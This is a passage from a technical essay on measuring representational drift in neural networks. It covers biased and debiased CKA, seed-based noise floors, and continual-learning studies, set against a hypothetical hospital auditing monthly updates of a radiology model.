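The effect is strongest when units outnumber inputs. Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe (2024), in *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, give an approximation for two unrelated tables of random numbers. When both have $n$ inputs and $p$ units, it comes to

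$$\mathrm{CKA}\approx\frac{p}{p+n+1}.$$

Two unrelated tables score about 0.67 with 500 inputs and 1,024 units, and about 0.20 with 2,000 inputs and 512 units. For a fixed probe set, the score approaches 1 as the number of units grows.

Real activations are usually less affected, because they are concentrated in fewer directions. Shi and colleagues show that when the rows of one table are shuffled at random, so that each input's activations are compared with those of some other input, the average score is exactly $\sqrt{D_X D_Y}/(n-1)$, where $D_X$ and $D_Y$ are the effective dimensions of the two tables. With 500 inputs and an effective dimension of 20 for both tables, the average is 0.04. The average rises with effective dimension. This slightly raises the CKA of a model that spreads its activity over more directions as it learns, which offsets some of the drift.

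The usual remedy is a *debiased* estimator, which Kornblith and colleagues adopted in a later version of their paper. Let $K$ and $H$ be the similarity tables $XX^{\top}$ and $YY^{\top}$, computed before centring and with their diagonals set to zero, and let $\mathbf{1}$ be a column of $n$ ones. Then

$$S(X,Y)=\frac{1}{n(n-3)}\left[\mathrm{tr}(KH)+\frac{(\mathbf{1}^{\top}K\mathbf{1})(\mathbf{1}^{\top}H\mathbf{1})}{(n-1)(n-2)}-\frac{2\,\mathbf{1}^{\top}KH\mathbf{1}}{n-2}\right]$$

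and debiased CKA is $S(X,Y)/\sqrt{S(X,X)\,S(Y,Y)}$. The first term compares the two tables without their diagonals, and the other two do the work of centring. The score can now be negative, and for unrelated tables it averages zero.

Murphy and colleagues compared the layers of two image networks with brain recordings of people looking at the same pictures. The recordings came from magnetoencephalography and functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI). For magnetoencephalography, ordinary CKA was just as high after they shuffled the recordings so that each picture was paired with the response to a different one. Debiased CKA was zero for the shuffled data and slightly positive for the correctly matched fMRI data. The hospitals could run the same check by shuffling the rows of the September table.

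Using more inputs also helps. In *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (2024), linear CKA between image networks stabilised at about 10,000 images. A small probe set tends to raise CKA, but noise can lower it. *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) shows that strong irrelevant noise in one of two otherwise identical representations can push CKA towards zero.

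Debiasing reduces the error in CKA but can't remove it entirely. In *Centered Kernel Distance*, Xiong, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues (2026) prove that no unbiased estimator exists for CKA or for squared Procrustes distance, and add that reducing the bias often makes the estimate more variable. They study a related quantity that does have an unbiased estimator, the squared distance between the two centred similarity tables without CKA's normalisation.

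For the September snapshots, this quantity is, up to a constant, $1^2=1$ for change A, which alters one energy by 1, and $5^2+5^2=50$ for change B, which alters two energies by 5 each. An unbiased estimator would therefore still give a much larger value for the harmless swap than for the new knowledge.

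## Continued training of medical models

The closest published case to the hospitals' model is the French medical language model in *A Causal Language Modeling Detour Improves Encoder Continued Pretraining* (Touchent and de la Clergerie, 2026). The researchers started from ModernCamemBERT, an *encoder* (a network that turns text into activations for classifiers and other programs to use) that had already been trained on general French web text. They trained it on a further 10 billion tokens of medical text, mostly research articles, guidelines and theses, along with clinical cases, medical questions and answers, and drug package inserts. Unlike the radiology model, this encoder had general knowledge from the start. The case is still useful because the researchers measured both the drift at every layer and the drift that chance alone produces.

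### Two training objectives

Encoders usually learn by *masked-word prediction*. Training hides some of the tokens, in this case 30%, and the network predicts them from the words on both sides. Chatbots learn by *next-word prediction*, in which the network predicts each token from the words before it, so it learns from every token. Touchent and de la Clergerie trained one copy of the encoder on masked words throughout. They trained another on next words for the 10 billion tokens, then returned it to masked words for 1 billion more. Both copies were trained on the same text with the same amount of computation, and both finished with masked-word training that hid 15% of tokens.

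The researchers then ran 500 held-out clinical cases and cancer reports through the two finished models, averaged the activations over each text's tokens, and computed linear CKA for each layer. They report drift as $1-\mathrm{CKA}$ in percent, and the overall drift between the two models was 56.5%. Finite-sample bias probably makes the percentages too low, because each layer has 768 units and there were only 500 texts.

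To find out how much of this was chance, they trained a second masked-word model on the same text, in the same order, with a different random seed. The seed affected only which tokens were hidden during training and which units were randomly switched off at each step, a technique called *dropout*. The drift between the two masked-word models was 49.7%.

### A noise floor for each layer

Without the control, an operator might well conclude from a drift of 56.5% that the change of objective had transformed the model. But two models that read the same text with the same objective, and presumably know much the same medicine, differ by nearly as much. The overall figure is therefore of little use, and Touchent and de la Clergerie compare the layers one at a time. Let $N_\ell$ be the activations of layer $\ell$ in the next-word model, and $M_\ell$ and $M'_\ell$ those in the two masked-word models.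 Their ratio is

$$r_\ell=\frac{1-\mathrm{CKA}(N_\ell,M_\ell)}{1-\mathrm{CKA}(M'_\ell,M_\ell)}.$$

A ratio of 1 means that changing the objective moved the layer no further than changing the seed. In the lowest eight layers (0 to 7), the ratio was between 5 and 44, though the paper's introduction gives a minimum of 9. In the other fourteen layers, it was close to 1.

If the overall percentages are plain averages over the 22 layers, the raw drift was largest in the deeper layers, where it was mostly noise, so ranking layers by raw drift would have picked out the wrong ones. Drift can't exceed 100%, so a ratio of at least 5 means that the noise floor in the lowest eight layers is at most 20%. For the overall floor to reach 49.7%, the floor in the other fourteen must average at least 67%. The change of objective may still have affected the deeper layers, since an effect there could be hidden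 in the noise.

When the hospitals repeat a month's update to measure their own noise floor, they should repeat it more than once and compute the floor separately for each layer. A single pair of models gives one value for the noise but doesn't show how much that value varies, so it is hard to tell whether 56.5% is unusually far above 49.7%. They should look at the drift as well as its ratio to the floor, because a layer with a floor of 0.1% would have a ratio of 44 after a drift of only 4.4%.

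A floor also applies only to the measure that produced it. Ding and colleagues point out that similarity measures disagree even about whether networks that differ only in their random starting weights learn similar representations.

### Whether the drift reflects knowledge

Both models were trained on the same package inserts. The drift between them can't measure how much medicine either has learned, because it excludes whatever both learned and encode in the same way. The next-word model might still have learned more from the text, because it predicted every token, while the masked-word model predicted only 30% of them.

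Touchent and de la Clergerie fine-tuned the models on eight French medical tasks, such as assigning diagnostic codes to cancer reports. They scored the models with F1, which penalises both missed cases and false alarms and has a maximum of 100. The original encoder averaged 56.7. The next-word model beat the masked-word model on every task, although on one by only 0.1 points. The researchers also repeated the training with the weights of some layers frozen.

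| Training on medical text | Average F1 |
|---|---|
| Masked words throughout | 58.9 |
| Next words, then masked words | 61.6 |
| The same, with layers 0–7 frozen during the next-word phase | 59.3 |
| The same, with layers 8–14 frozen during the next-word phase | 61.2 |
| The same, with layers 0–7 frozen during the return to masked words | 61.2 |

Freezing the lowest layers during the next-word phase removed most of the benefit, and the result was not statistically distinguishable from that of masked-word training. Freezing the middle layers had little effect. So the layers whose drift exceeded the noise were also the ones that had to change for the model to improve. This is good evidence that a noise floor can separate useful change from chance, which could not have been done here with raw drift alone.

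It is much weaker evidence that the useful change was medical knowledge. In another test, the researchers inserted a short statement, such as the dose of a drug that a patient had received, into a medical document. They then trained a small classifier on each model's activations to detect whether the document contained a given statement. The classifier was correct 62.2% of the time with the next-word model and 51.6% with the masked-word model, where guessing would give 50%. The answer is in the document, so the task depends on keeping track of a long text rather than on knowing medicine. Better tracking of long texts would explain the scores on the eight tasks fairly well. Scores rose by 3.3 to 6.1 points on three tasks with long documents, and by 0.1 and 0.5 points on the two tasks with the shortest texts. But they rose by only 1 to 2 points on two other tasks with long documents.

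Greater drift did not come with greater improvement either. The researchers repeated the comparison with an encoder of 350 million parameters instead of 150 million, trained on 25 billion tokens. The drift between the two objectives rose to 67.2%, but the benefit fell from 2.8 points to 1.2. Model size and length of training both changed, so drift may not be the reason for the smaller benefit. Even so, an operator couldn't have used one model's drift to predict the other's improvement.

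The useful change was also hard to locate. When the researchers copied the lowest layers of the finished next-word model into the masked-word model, performance on one diagnostic task got slightly worse. They suggest that the deeper layers had adapted to the lower ones during training. So a layer with a high ratio doesn't necessarily hold new knowledge that an evaluator could extract and examine on its own.

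Drift can also persist long after its cause is gone. Up to 8 billion more tokens of masked-word training changed the drift between the two objectives by only 0.6 percentage points. If the hospitals changed their training method in April, the September snapshot might still differ from March's mainly because of that change.

All eight tasks are medical, so they don't measure widening. In the radiology example, the improvement would count as in-domain refinement. Tests of clinical knowledge on successive snapshots would measure learning more directly.

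### Prostate scans

A second medical study had almost the opposite result, with very little drift and some sizeable differences in performance. *Continual Pretraining Prostate MRI ViT Encoder for Task Alignment* (Sidiqi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared three versions of an image encoder. The *pretrained* version had learned to fill in hidden parts of 5,524 magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) scans of the prostate. The *continually pretrained* version was then also trained on 396 scans to outline the prostate. This step used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and trains small matrices added to them. The *fine-tuned* version was the pretrained encoder after training on one final task, either outlining suspected tumours or grading scans on PI-RADS, a scale that radiologists use for the likelihood of cancer.

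| Versions compared by CKA | Layer 3 | Layer 5 | Layer 7 | Layer 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained and continually pretrained | 0.997 | 0.996 | 0.997 | 0.995 |
| Pretrained and fine-tuned to outline tumours | 0.918 | 0.915 | 0.893 | 0.340 |
| Continually pretrained and fine-tuned to outline tumours | 0.915 | 0.910 | 0.890 | 0.344 |
| Pretrained and fine-tuned to grade scans | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.993 |
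| Continually pretrained and fine-tuned to grade scans | 0.997 | 0.997 | 0.997 | 0.989 |

The pretrained and continually pretrained encoders are almost identical by CKA, but they performed differently when Sidiqi and colleagues fine-tuned them on the same tasks. The continually pretrained encoder scored higher at recognising scans of grade 3 or above, with an area under the curve (AUC) of 79.9 compared with 74.8, where 50 is guessing and 100 is perfect. It scored lower at identifying the zone of the prostate, with an AUC of 70.4 compared with 72.6. The standard deviations are around 2 to 2.6, so chance may explain part of these differences. Sidiqi and colleagues suggest that performance on such tasks depends on subtle changes in a few directions of the activations, which CKA's squared weighting makes hard to detect.

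Fine-tuning to outline tumours lowered CKA at layer 11 to 0.340, while fine-tuning to grade scans left it at 0.993, although both tasks belong to the same field. The difference may come from the form of the answer, since an outline needs a decision at every point in the scan and a grade is a single number. If a hospital fine-tuned its radiology model to produce outlines, the model's final layers might therefore change substantially, even if it learned only about radiographs.

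Sidiqi and colleagues argue that changes in geometry accompanied changes in performance for tumour outlines. At layer 11, the continually pretrained encoder was slightly closer to the fine-tuned one than the pretrained encoder was, with a CKA of 0.344 compared with 0.340. Starting from it also produced outlines that overlapped slightly better with the radiologists', at 0.253 compared with 0.248 on a scale from 0 to 1. However, at the other three layers the continually pretrained encoder was further from the fine-tuned one than the pretrained encoder was. They also report no seed control, and given the French study's results, a CKA difference of 0.004 is hard to trust without one.

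Large drift can also accompany very different outcomes. In *Pre-trained Models Succeed in Medical Imaging with Representation Similarity Degradation*, Zu, Xie and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned three general image encoders to recognise skin lesions, running each 20 times. For all three, CKA with the original encoder usually ended below 0.45. The researchers then tested how well the fine-tuned encoders could still sort everyday photographs, by giving each photograph the label of those with the most similar activations. The three encoders were right about 72%, 23% and 6% of the time. Knowing only that CKA was below 0.45 would not have been enough to tell them apart. The encoder that scored 72% had originally been trained on labels for the same collection of photographs, which probably helped it.

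### Drift and the subject of the training data

The best evidence that drift can carry information about subject matter comes from *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks*. In it, Cui, Kumar and colleagues (2022) tested whether copies of a network fine-tuned on less familiar material ended up further from the original. They took an image network trained on photographs and fine-tuned separate copies on photographs, clip art, sketches and doodles. They also took XLM-RoBERTa, a language model trained on 100 languages, with more English than any other, and taught separate copies to judge how similar two sentences are in English, Spanish, Polish or Russian. They repeated each run ten times.

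To measure familiarity independently of these networks, they trained a small classifier to tell the original kind of material from the new kind. If it often failed, the two kinds were close. They then computed the rank correlation between this closeness and the CKA between each copy and the original network, and averaged the correlation over layers. The correlation is positive if copies trained on closer material stay more similar to the original. It was 0.675 for images but −0.231 for text, because the Russian copy appeared more similar to the original than it should have.

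The problem was the probe set, because Cui and colleagues computed each copy's CKA on test inputs from the domain it had just learned. The Russian copy got Russian sentences and the English copy got English ones. Similar inputs tend to have similar activations in any network, especially in the early layers, so part of the CKA score reflects the inputs rather than the networks. In one demonstration, the researchers added so much random noise to two copies of an image network that the copies no longer had anything useful in common. On 20 images, CKA between their first layers was 0.99, higher than the 0.95 between the original network and a fine-tuned copy.

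The remedy is *deconfounded CKA*, which removes the similarity of the inputs before comparing the networks. Let $K$ and $H$ be the tables of similarities between probe inputs in the two networks, and let $K_0$ be the same kind of table computed from the inputs themselves, for instance from the pixels of the images. The first step is to find the multiple of $K_0$ that best fits $K$, by ordinary least squares, and subtract it:

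$$K' = K-\hat\alpha K_0,\qquad \hat\alpha=\frac{\langle K_0,K\rangle}{\langle K_0,K_0\rangle},$$

where $\langle\cdot,\cdot\rangle$ multiplies the matching entries of two tables and adds up the results. What remains in $K'$ is the part of the pattern that the inputs don't explain, at least not in a linear way. The same step turns $H$ into $H'$. A genuine table of dot products never has negative eigenvalues, but the subtraction can create some, so the second step sets these to zero. (Cui and colleagues also rescale the result, which makes no difference to CKA.) The last step is to compute CKA from the two corrected tables in the usual way.

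Suppose $K=3K_0+E$ and $H=3K_0+F$, where $K_0$, $E$ and $F$ are centred, equal in size and uncorrelated. The networks share only the input term $3K_0$, but their CKA is $9/(\sqrt{10}\cdot\sqrt{10})=0.90$. Ignoring the adjustment for negative eigenvalues, the subtraction leaves $E$ and $F$, whose similarity is 0. In the demonstration with real networks, the correction lowered the score from 0.99 to 0.43 for the two noisy networks and from 0.95 to 0.72 for the original and fine-tuned pair, so the fine-tuned pair correctly scored higher.

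The correction raised the correlation between similarity and closeness of domain from 0.675 to 0.751 for images, and from −0.231 to 0.717 for text. Cui and colleagues had reported corrected values of 0.895 and 0.924 in a preliminary version of the paper, so the direction of the result is more certain than its strength. Each correlation is also based on only four domains. The ten repetitions show that the result doesn't depend much on the random seed, but it may not hold for another kind of image or another language.

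This result is encouraging for the hospitals, but it comes with caveats. Cui and colleagues gave every image domain the same number of training images and steps, whereas a hospital's updates vary in size from month to month. They also changed the probe set with the domain, while the hospitals would keep theirs fixed. Cui and colleagues expect the correction to make little difference to conclusions within a single domain, so the hospitals can't rely on it to compensate for an unsuitable set of radiographs.

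More importantly, their experiment relates drift to how unfamiliar the training data was, not to how much the model learned about a new subject. A month of pharmacology might well cause more drift than a month of ordinary reports, but so might a month of images from a new scanner. The hospitals also have the training data, so they could use the same kind of classifier to check whether this month's reports differ from last month's, without looking at any activations.

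Cui and colleagues also ran Ding and colleagues' test on corrupted photographs, using 50 image networks of their own. The average rank correlation was 0.139 with CKA and 0.145 with the correction, so even the corrected score was only very weakly related to differences in ability between those networks.

### Later evidence on familiar material

No one seems to have published a direct repetition of the domain experiment since. *Measuring Domain Shifts using Deep Learning Remote Photoplethysmography Model Similarity* (2024), a study of networks that estimate a person's pulse from video, proposes using CKA to measure how much two datasets differ. It warns that changing the dataset within a comparison may introduce incidental differences between the inputs, a problem similar to the one Cui and colleagues tried to correct.

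The closest later test used computer code. In *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions*, Liu, Neubig and Xiong (2026) trained small language models on web text, switching some of them partway through to a mixture of web text and code. They then fine-tuned all the models on Python. Fine-tuning changed the final layer's activations on programming problems less in the models that had already trained on code. This agrees with Cui and colleagues' finding that familiar material causes less drift.

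The fine-tuned models ended up highly similar to each other by CKA, whether or not they had previously trained on code, even though they were not equally good at predicting code. In the smallest models, with 70 million parameters, earlier training on code lowered the prediction error on Python from 2.656 to 2.504. The differences in drift were also less pronounced when Liu and colleagues used web text as the probe set, so an operator whose probes contained no code would have had less chance of noticing that the models had learned to program.

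## Networks that learn a known sequence of tasks

Nobody knew exactly how much medicine the French encoder had learned, so its drift could not be compared with a known amount. Research on *continual learning*, in which one network learns a sequence of tasks, comes closer to providing one. The researchers choose the tasks and save a snapshot of the network after each, so they know how many tasks it had been trained on by then. If drift measures how much a network has learned, it should grow with that number.

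Si and Qin took 100 classes of photographs from ImageNet, a large labelled collection, and divided them into 20 tasks of five classes each. A ResNet-18, a standard image network whose layers form four stages, learned the tasks in a fixed order, starting from random weights. After every task, they ran the same held-out images from task 1 through the network. These images correspond to the hospitals' radiographs.

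They also replaced the network's usual normalisation layers, which keep running averages of the training data, with layers that normalise each image separately. The running averages would have shifted with every new task, changing the activations even if the network had learned nothing.

### Four ways to learn the next task

Si and Qin compared four training methods. *Naive training* uses only the current task's images and does nothing to protect earlier tasks. *Experience replay* mixes in stored images from earlier tasks, here 300 per class. *Elastic weight consolidation* (EWC) penalises changes to each weight in proportion to its estimated importance to earlier tasks. *Learning without forgetting* (LwF) stores no old images. It saves a copy of the network before the new task begins, then penalises the network when its scores for the old classes on the new images differ from the copy's.

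The naive network learned each new task and quickly lost the earlier ones. The network with replay kept high accuracy on the earlier tasks while learning new ones. LwF came in between. With EWC at the strong setting Si and Qin used, the activations hardly changed, but the network learned the later tasks poorly.

### Drift under replay

Replay is the most informative case for the hospitals, because forgetting can't explain much of the drift in a network that still performs well on its old tasks. In the replay networks, direct drift grew steadily with the number of tasks between two snapshots, and it grew faster in the later stages than in the earlier ones.

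A second experiment gave the same result in a very different network. Si and Qin trained a recurrent network, which carries its activity forward from each step of a sequence to the next, on 18 tasks modelled on laboratory tests of cognition. In some tasks the network has to respond in the direction of a stimulus or opposite to it, and in others it has to compare two stimuli. With replay, accuracy on almost every earlier task stayed at 95% or above. But the correlation between two snapshots of the network's activity on the same trials fell steadily as more tasks came between them, reaching 0.59 for the first and last snapshots. The correlation was slightly higher, about 0.63, for the units' average activity over a trial, and much lower, about 0.43, for the time course of individual units.

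So drift rose with the number of tasks learned in both kinds of network, while old abilities survived, as an operator would hope. But networks that had learned more tasks had also trained for longer, and Si and Qin cite work in which networks drift just because they keep training on a task they have already mastered. Their experiment has no control network that kept training on task 1 for as long as the others trained on all 20, so it can't separate the effect of new knowledge from that of extra training. All the networks also learned the tasks in the same order, which makes the effect of the number of tasks hard to separate from the effect of particular tasks.

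The hospitals could run this control themselves. They would train a copy of the March snapshot until September on reports much like those it had already seen, with the same number of updates, and measure its drift. Only drift beyond that level would need to be explained by new material.

Drift also depended on the training method. The same 20 tasks produced gradual drift with replay, an intermediate amount with LwF and almost none with EWC. EWC's low drift fairly reflected how little the network had learned. The other results are harder to interpret because Si and Qin did not match the methods for how well they learned new tasks, how well they kept old ones, or how far the weights moved. They therefore present the comparison as qualitative and give no figure for drift per task learned. An operator who changed the training method would have to set the drift threshold again.

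### The same drift measured by CKA

Si and Qin also computed CKA on the task-1 images for the network with replay, after scaling every activation vector to length 1. In stages 2 to 4, CKA between snapshots one task apart was 0.87 to 0.97. Between the first and last snapshots, 19 tasks apart, it was still about 0.68 to 0.80. Because the individual activation vectors changed far more, much of their drift was probably close to a rotation.

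This stability is a drawback for detecting learning. The network learned to recognise 95 new classes between those two snapshots, but the similarities between the old images changed only moderately. Replay probably contributes to this stability, because it keeps training the network to tell the old classes apart.

CKA drift also did not grow in proportion to the number of tasks. If the same stage was most stable after one task and after nineteen, and the same stage was least stable, then $1-\mathrm{CKA}$ rose from 0.03 to 0.20 in the most stable stage and from 0.13 to 0.32 in the least stable. Nineteen tasks would then have caused only about two and a half to seven times as much drift as one.

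The earliest stage was an exception. Its CKA was only about 0.64 even between adjacent snapshots, and it varied widely between trained networks. However, the earlier stages changed more slowly than the later ones when measured by direct drift, possibly because direct drift, unlike CKA, includes activity common to all the images. If that shared part is large and stable, each vector can stay close to its old position while the differences between images change considerably.

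Whatever the cause, an operator looking for the layer with the lowest CKA would have picked the first stage. Early layers in image networks mostly respond to simple features such as edges and colours, so they are unlikely to hold knowledge of a new subject. A separate noise floor for each layer, like the one in the French study, would help avoid this mistake.

### Anchoring the old representation

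In most of these comparisons, drift and learning vary together with other things. Si and Qin also changed drift deliberately, while keeping the tasks and the training method the same. They stored the network's activations on images from task 1, then trained it on the remaining tasks with replay and an added penalty:

$$\text{loss}=\text{replay loss}+\lambda\,r^2.$$

Here $r$ is the direct drift of those images since the end of task 1, and $r^2$ is an average over stages 3 and 4. A larger $\lambda$ restricts changes to the old representation more strongly.

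As $\lambda$ increased, the network drifted less and stayed accurate on task 1, but it learned each new task less well.

This is the strongest link between drift and learning in the study, but it shows only that the networks needed some freedom to change their old representations in order to learn, not that all of their drift contributed to learning. Si and Qin add that the penalty may have interfered with learning for reasons unrelated to drift, and that another kind of anchor might interfere less.

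The experiment also suggests that if a developer met a drift bound by adding a penalty like this one to the monthly update, the model might become worse at learning the radiology the updates are supposed to teach.

### A measure that levels off

The sequences so far had 18 or 20 tasks, whereas a deployed model could go on learning for years. Kim, Kim and Sohn (2025), in *Measuring Representational Shifts in Continual Learning*, studied what happens to drift over longer sequences. They define a measure called *representation discrepancy*. If $x_i$ and $y_i$ are the activation vectors of probe input $i$ in the earlier and later snapshots, the discrepancy is

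$$D=\min_{T}\,\max_i\,\lVert x_i-T y_i\rVert,$$

where $T$ can be any linear map. In other words, $D$ is the error for the worst-fitting input after the best possible linear reconstruction of the old activations from the new ones. Procrustes distance allows only rotations and reflections, and adds up the errors over all the inputs.

$D$ allows every linear map because a linear probe can absorb one. If $D$ is close to zero, a probe on the later snapshot can recover almost everything that a probe on the earlier one could. In Kim and colleagues' experiments, $D$ was closely related to the loss of probe accuracy on an old task, with an $R^2$ (the share of variation that a straight line explains) of 0.88 on one set of images and 0.74 on another.

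Because $D$ is hard to analyse directly, they derive an upper bound for it. Let $\omega$ be the furthest that any probe input has moved in the layer below, divided by the length of the longest activation vector that layer had in the earlier snapshot. Under some assumptions about the weights,

$$D\le C\,\frac{\omega^2+\omega}{\omega^2+1}.$$

The constant $C$ depends on the earlier snapshot and is proportional to the length of the longest activation vector in the layer.

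| Movement in the layer below, $\omega$ | Upper bound on $D$ |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.11 $C$ |
| 0.5 | 0.60 $C$ |
| 1 | 1.00 $C$ |
| 2.4 | 1.21 $C$ |
| 10 | 1.09 $C$ |
| Without limit | 1.00 $C$ |

Kim and colleagues assume that $\omega$ grows roughly in proportion to the number of tasks. Under this assumption, the bound rises to a shallow peak and then settles at $C$. They also show that the bound can level off sooner in upper layers and later in networks with more units per layer.

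They tested this on sequences of 50 image tasks. The loss of probe accuracy on the first task grew for about 10 tasks and then stayed within a narrow range. The bound computed from the activations levelled off after about 10 tasks on one set of images and 15 on the other. Upper layers did level off sooner. Even after 50 tasks, the networks had not forgotten everything, since their representation was still much closer than an untrained network's to the one they had after the first task.

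Some of this levelling off follows from the definition of $D$. If $T$ is zero, the error is the length of the longest old activation vector, so $D$ can't exceed that length however much the network changes. The limit $C$ is never smaller than that length, so the informative part of the bound is how quickly it rises. CKA drift and normalised Procrustes distance also have upper limits.

A measure that has levelled off can't quantify new knowledge. If the hospitals compared every monthly snapshot with March's, the measured drift might level off after a year even if the model was still learning new subjects. The drift would level off first in the upper layers, which in image networks tend to be more specialised. Comparing each month with the previous one would avoid this problem, but a model that learned a little pharmacology every month might never cross the threshold.

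Another obstacle is that $D$ responds to lost information, whereas widening adds information. In the earlier toy example with three units, $D$ is 0 when the third unit becomes active, because the old activations can still be read, and 1 when the third unit falls silent. Unlike CKA and Procrustes distance, $D$ therefore distinguishes a loss from a gain, but it does not detect the gain.

Exchanging the two snapshots reverses this. The quantity

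$$D'=\min_T\,\max_i\,\lVert y_i-Tx_i\rVert$$

is 1 in the toy example when the third unit becomes active and 0 when it falls silent. It could be a better starting point for detecting widening than a symmetric score. It would still react to any re-encoding that isn't linear, and it needs more probe inputs than units, or some $T$ will usually fit perfectly.

### What linear probes find

Kim and colleagues judge drift by its effect on linear probes, and such probes often show much less damage than CKA does. In *Probing Representation Forgetting in Supervised and Unsupervised Continual Learning*, Davari, Asadi and colleagues trained two kinds of image network on one task and then on a second. They fitted a new probe for the first task before and after training on the second, and compared the results with CKA scores from an earlier study with the same set-up.

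| Part of the network | Probe accuracy before | Probe accuracy after | CKA |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet, first block | 63.5% | 64.6% | 0.97 |
| ResNet, second-last block | 80.1% | 79.0% | 0.31 |
| ResNet, last block | 85.8% | 80.1% | 0.22 |
| VGG, last block | 81.5% | 75.5% | 0.66 |

The ResNet's second-last block lost only about one point of accuracy, although its CKA fell to 0.31. The last blocks of the two networks lost similar amounts of accuracy, even though CKA was 0.22 in one and 0.66 in the other. Accuracy improved slightly in the first block.

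Davari and colleagues conclude that representations often forget much less than a network's outputs suggest. Hess, Verwimp and colleagues (2023), in *Knowledge Accumulation in Continually Learned Representations and the Issue of Feature Forgetting*, argue that this conclusion depends on the starting point. A network that has already learned several image tasks has features that work fairly well for the next one, so a probe does well before training on that task even begins. They therefore measure *relative forgetting*, the share of the improvement from training on a task that later disappears:

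$$\frac{\text{accuracy just after the task}-\text{accuracy now}}{\text{accuracy just after the task}-\text{accuracy just before it}}.$$

If probe accuracy rose from 70% to 85% during a task and later fell to 72%, the absolute loss would be 13 points, but the relative loss would be 87% of the 15-point gain. In the experiments with naive training, networks lost nearly all of what they had gained from each task except the first few.

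To find out what remained of those first tasks, Hess and colleagues trained more networks on the same sequence with one task left out. Immediately after training on a task, a network scored 12 to 23 points higher on it than a network that had skipped it. By the end of the sequence, the advantage was only 0.1 to 2.3 points, so almost all the remaining knowledge of the task could have come from training on the other tasks.

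The number of tasks a network has been trained on is therefore a poor measure of the knowledge it retains, unless its training protects what it learned earlier. Under naive training, an operator could see drift accumulate over 19 tasks even though the network had retained very little that was specific to most of them.

### Usefulness for a task never taught

Hess and colleagues also measured *knowledge accumulation*, which is closer to breadth. They divided a collection of photographs into 20 tasks of five classes each, trained networks on 19, and used linear probes to test how well the representation worked on the twentieth. Knowledge accumulation is the improvement over an untrained network.

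They did not measure drift, but they tested replay, LwF and a form of weight anchoring related to EWC, so their results can be compared with Si and Qin's.

| Method | Drift on old images, Si and Qin | Probe accuracy just after each task, Hess and colleagues | Improvement on the untaught task, Hess and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replay | Gradual, growing with each task | 81.5% | 24.7 points |
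| Learning without forgetting | Intermediate | 85.2% | 32.1 points |
| Weight anchoring | Almost none | 79.2% | 25.9 points |

Weight anchoring and replay scored about the same, given standard errors of one to two points, and naive training matched both at 24.9 points. LwF did best. If drift indicated how broadly useful a representation had become, weight anchoring should have scored far below replay. The comparison is only suggestive, because the two studies used different images and different versions of weight anchoring, perhaps at very different strengths. Hess and colleagues also stored only 20 images per class for replay, and found that storing more improved the result.

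Another of their comparisons shows how large the effect of forgetting is. They saved a copy of the naive network after every task and fitted a single probe to the activations of all the copies together. The copies had learned exactly as the naive network had, but together they retained everything that any of them had learned. The improvement on the untaught task was 36.5 points. Excluding what came from the first task, that is almost three times the naive network's gain. Much of the naive network's drift had evidently replaced useful features, and a similarity score for the network would not have distinguished that part from the rest.

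The untaught task was another five classes of photographs, so an improvement on it shows that the features had become more general within photography, but not that the network had learned about a different field. The hospitals could use the same method fairly easily by fitting a probe for a pharmacology question to each month's snapshot and checking whether its accuracy rises, though someone would still have to choose the question.

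### New learning along old directions

Deng, Liu and colleagues (2026) found in *Early Learning Shapes Later Directions of Representation Change in Continual Learning* that later changes in a network's representations partly follow old directions. An operator could track the direction of drift as well as its size, but knowledge of a new subject may not appear entirely as movement in a direction the network had never used.

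They trained four kinds of image network on short sequences of tasks with replay, starting from networks that had already learned from a large collection of photographs. They recorded how the activations of images from the first task moved while the networks learned the second, and extracted the 8 to 24 main directions of that movement. They call these directions the *scaffold*. If $M$ is the table of later movements, after subtracting the average movement, and the columns of $U$ are the scaffold's directions, then

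$$\text{coverage}=\frac{\lVert MU\rVert_F^2}{\lVert M\rVert_F^2}$$

is the share of later drift that lies along the scaffold.

The scaffold's coverage of the drift was higher than that of comparable random directions at every later task, but the effect was modest. During the last task on one set of images, the scaffold accounted for about 3% to 12% of the drift, depending on the network. For a ResNet-18, the scaffold's 8 directions, out of 512 possible, accounted for 8.6%, whereas 8 directions chosen entirely at random would account for 1.6% on average. The difference was much smaller for another network, at 12.1% compared with 10.4%. Without replay, the preference for early directions was less consistent.

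The directions also depended on what the network had learned earlier. Deng and colleagues made two copies of a network after its first task, gave each a different second task, and then trained both on identical images in an identical order. The scaffold from a copy's own second task covered more of its later drift than the other copy's scaffold did, by 38% to 22% in the clearest case. So the activations of two hospitals' models trained on the same pharmacology reports might move in different directions because of radiology updates from the year before. An operator would have to take that history into account to identify the new subject from the direction of drift.

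Deng and colleagues then penalised movement along the scaffold, much as Si and Qin had penalised all movement of the old representation. They compared this with penalties on random directions that suppressed a similar amount of drift. The penalty on the scaffold slowed learning more in all eight combinations of network and image collection, lowering average accuracy on the new task during training by a further 6 to 22 percentage points. Two models could therefore show similar reductions in drift but differ considerably in how much they could still learn.

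## The same lessons taught by different update methods

In three studies of language models, researchers taught copies of a model the same material in more than one way. In each study, copies that had learned about equally well drifted by quite different amounts. If drift measured how much a model has learned, those copies would have drifted by about the same amount. Si and Qin's earlier comparison of training methods couldn't test this prediction, because some of their networks learned the later tasks much better than others. The language model studies come closer to testing it.

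### Seven languages and three places to store them

Wu taught a language model to inflect words in seven languages, one after another, with 5,000 training examples per language: Northern Sami, Navajo, Armenian, Gulf Arabic, Albanian, Macedonian and Amharic. The model was given a word's dictionary form and a list of grammatical features, and had to produce only the matching form. Most of this was new to the model, and each answer was either right or wrong.

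The model has 48 layers and an *N-gram memory*, a table of 320 million rows of numbers that its developers trained together with the rest of the network. For each token, the model uses the latest two and three tokens to look up 16 rows, and it adds their contents to its activations at the second layer.

Wu compared three methods for storing the new material. The first trained only the memory-table rows that the model looked up for the current language's examples. The second trained one low-rank adapter, of the kind used in the prostate study, and kept training it on each new language. The third trained a fresh adapter for each language and merged it into the main weights before the next language began. All three methods used the same examples in the same order and the same number of training steps, but they differed in how many parameters they could adjust. A full adapter has 2.79 billion,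 while the rows for one language have roughly 16 million.

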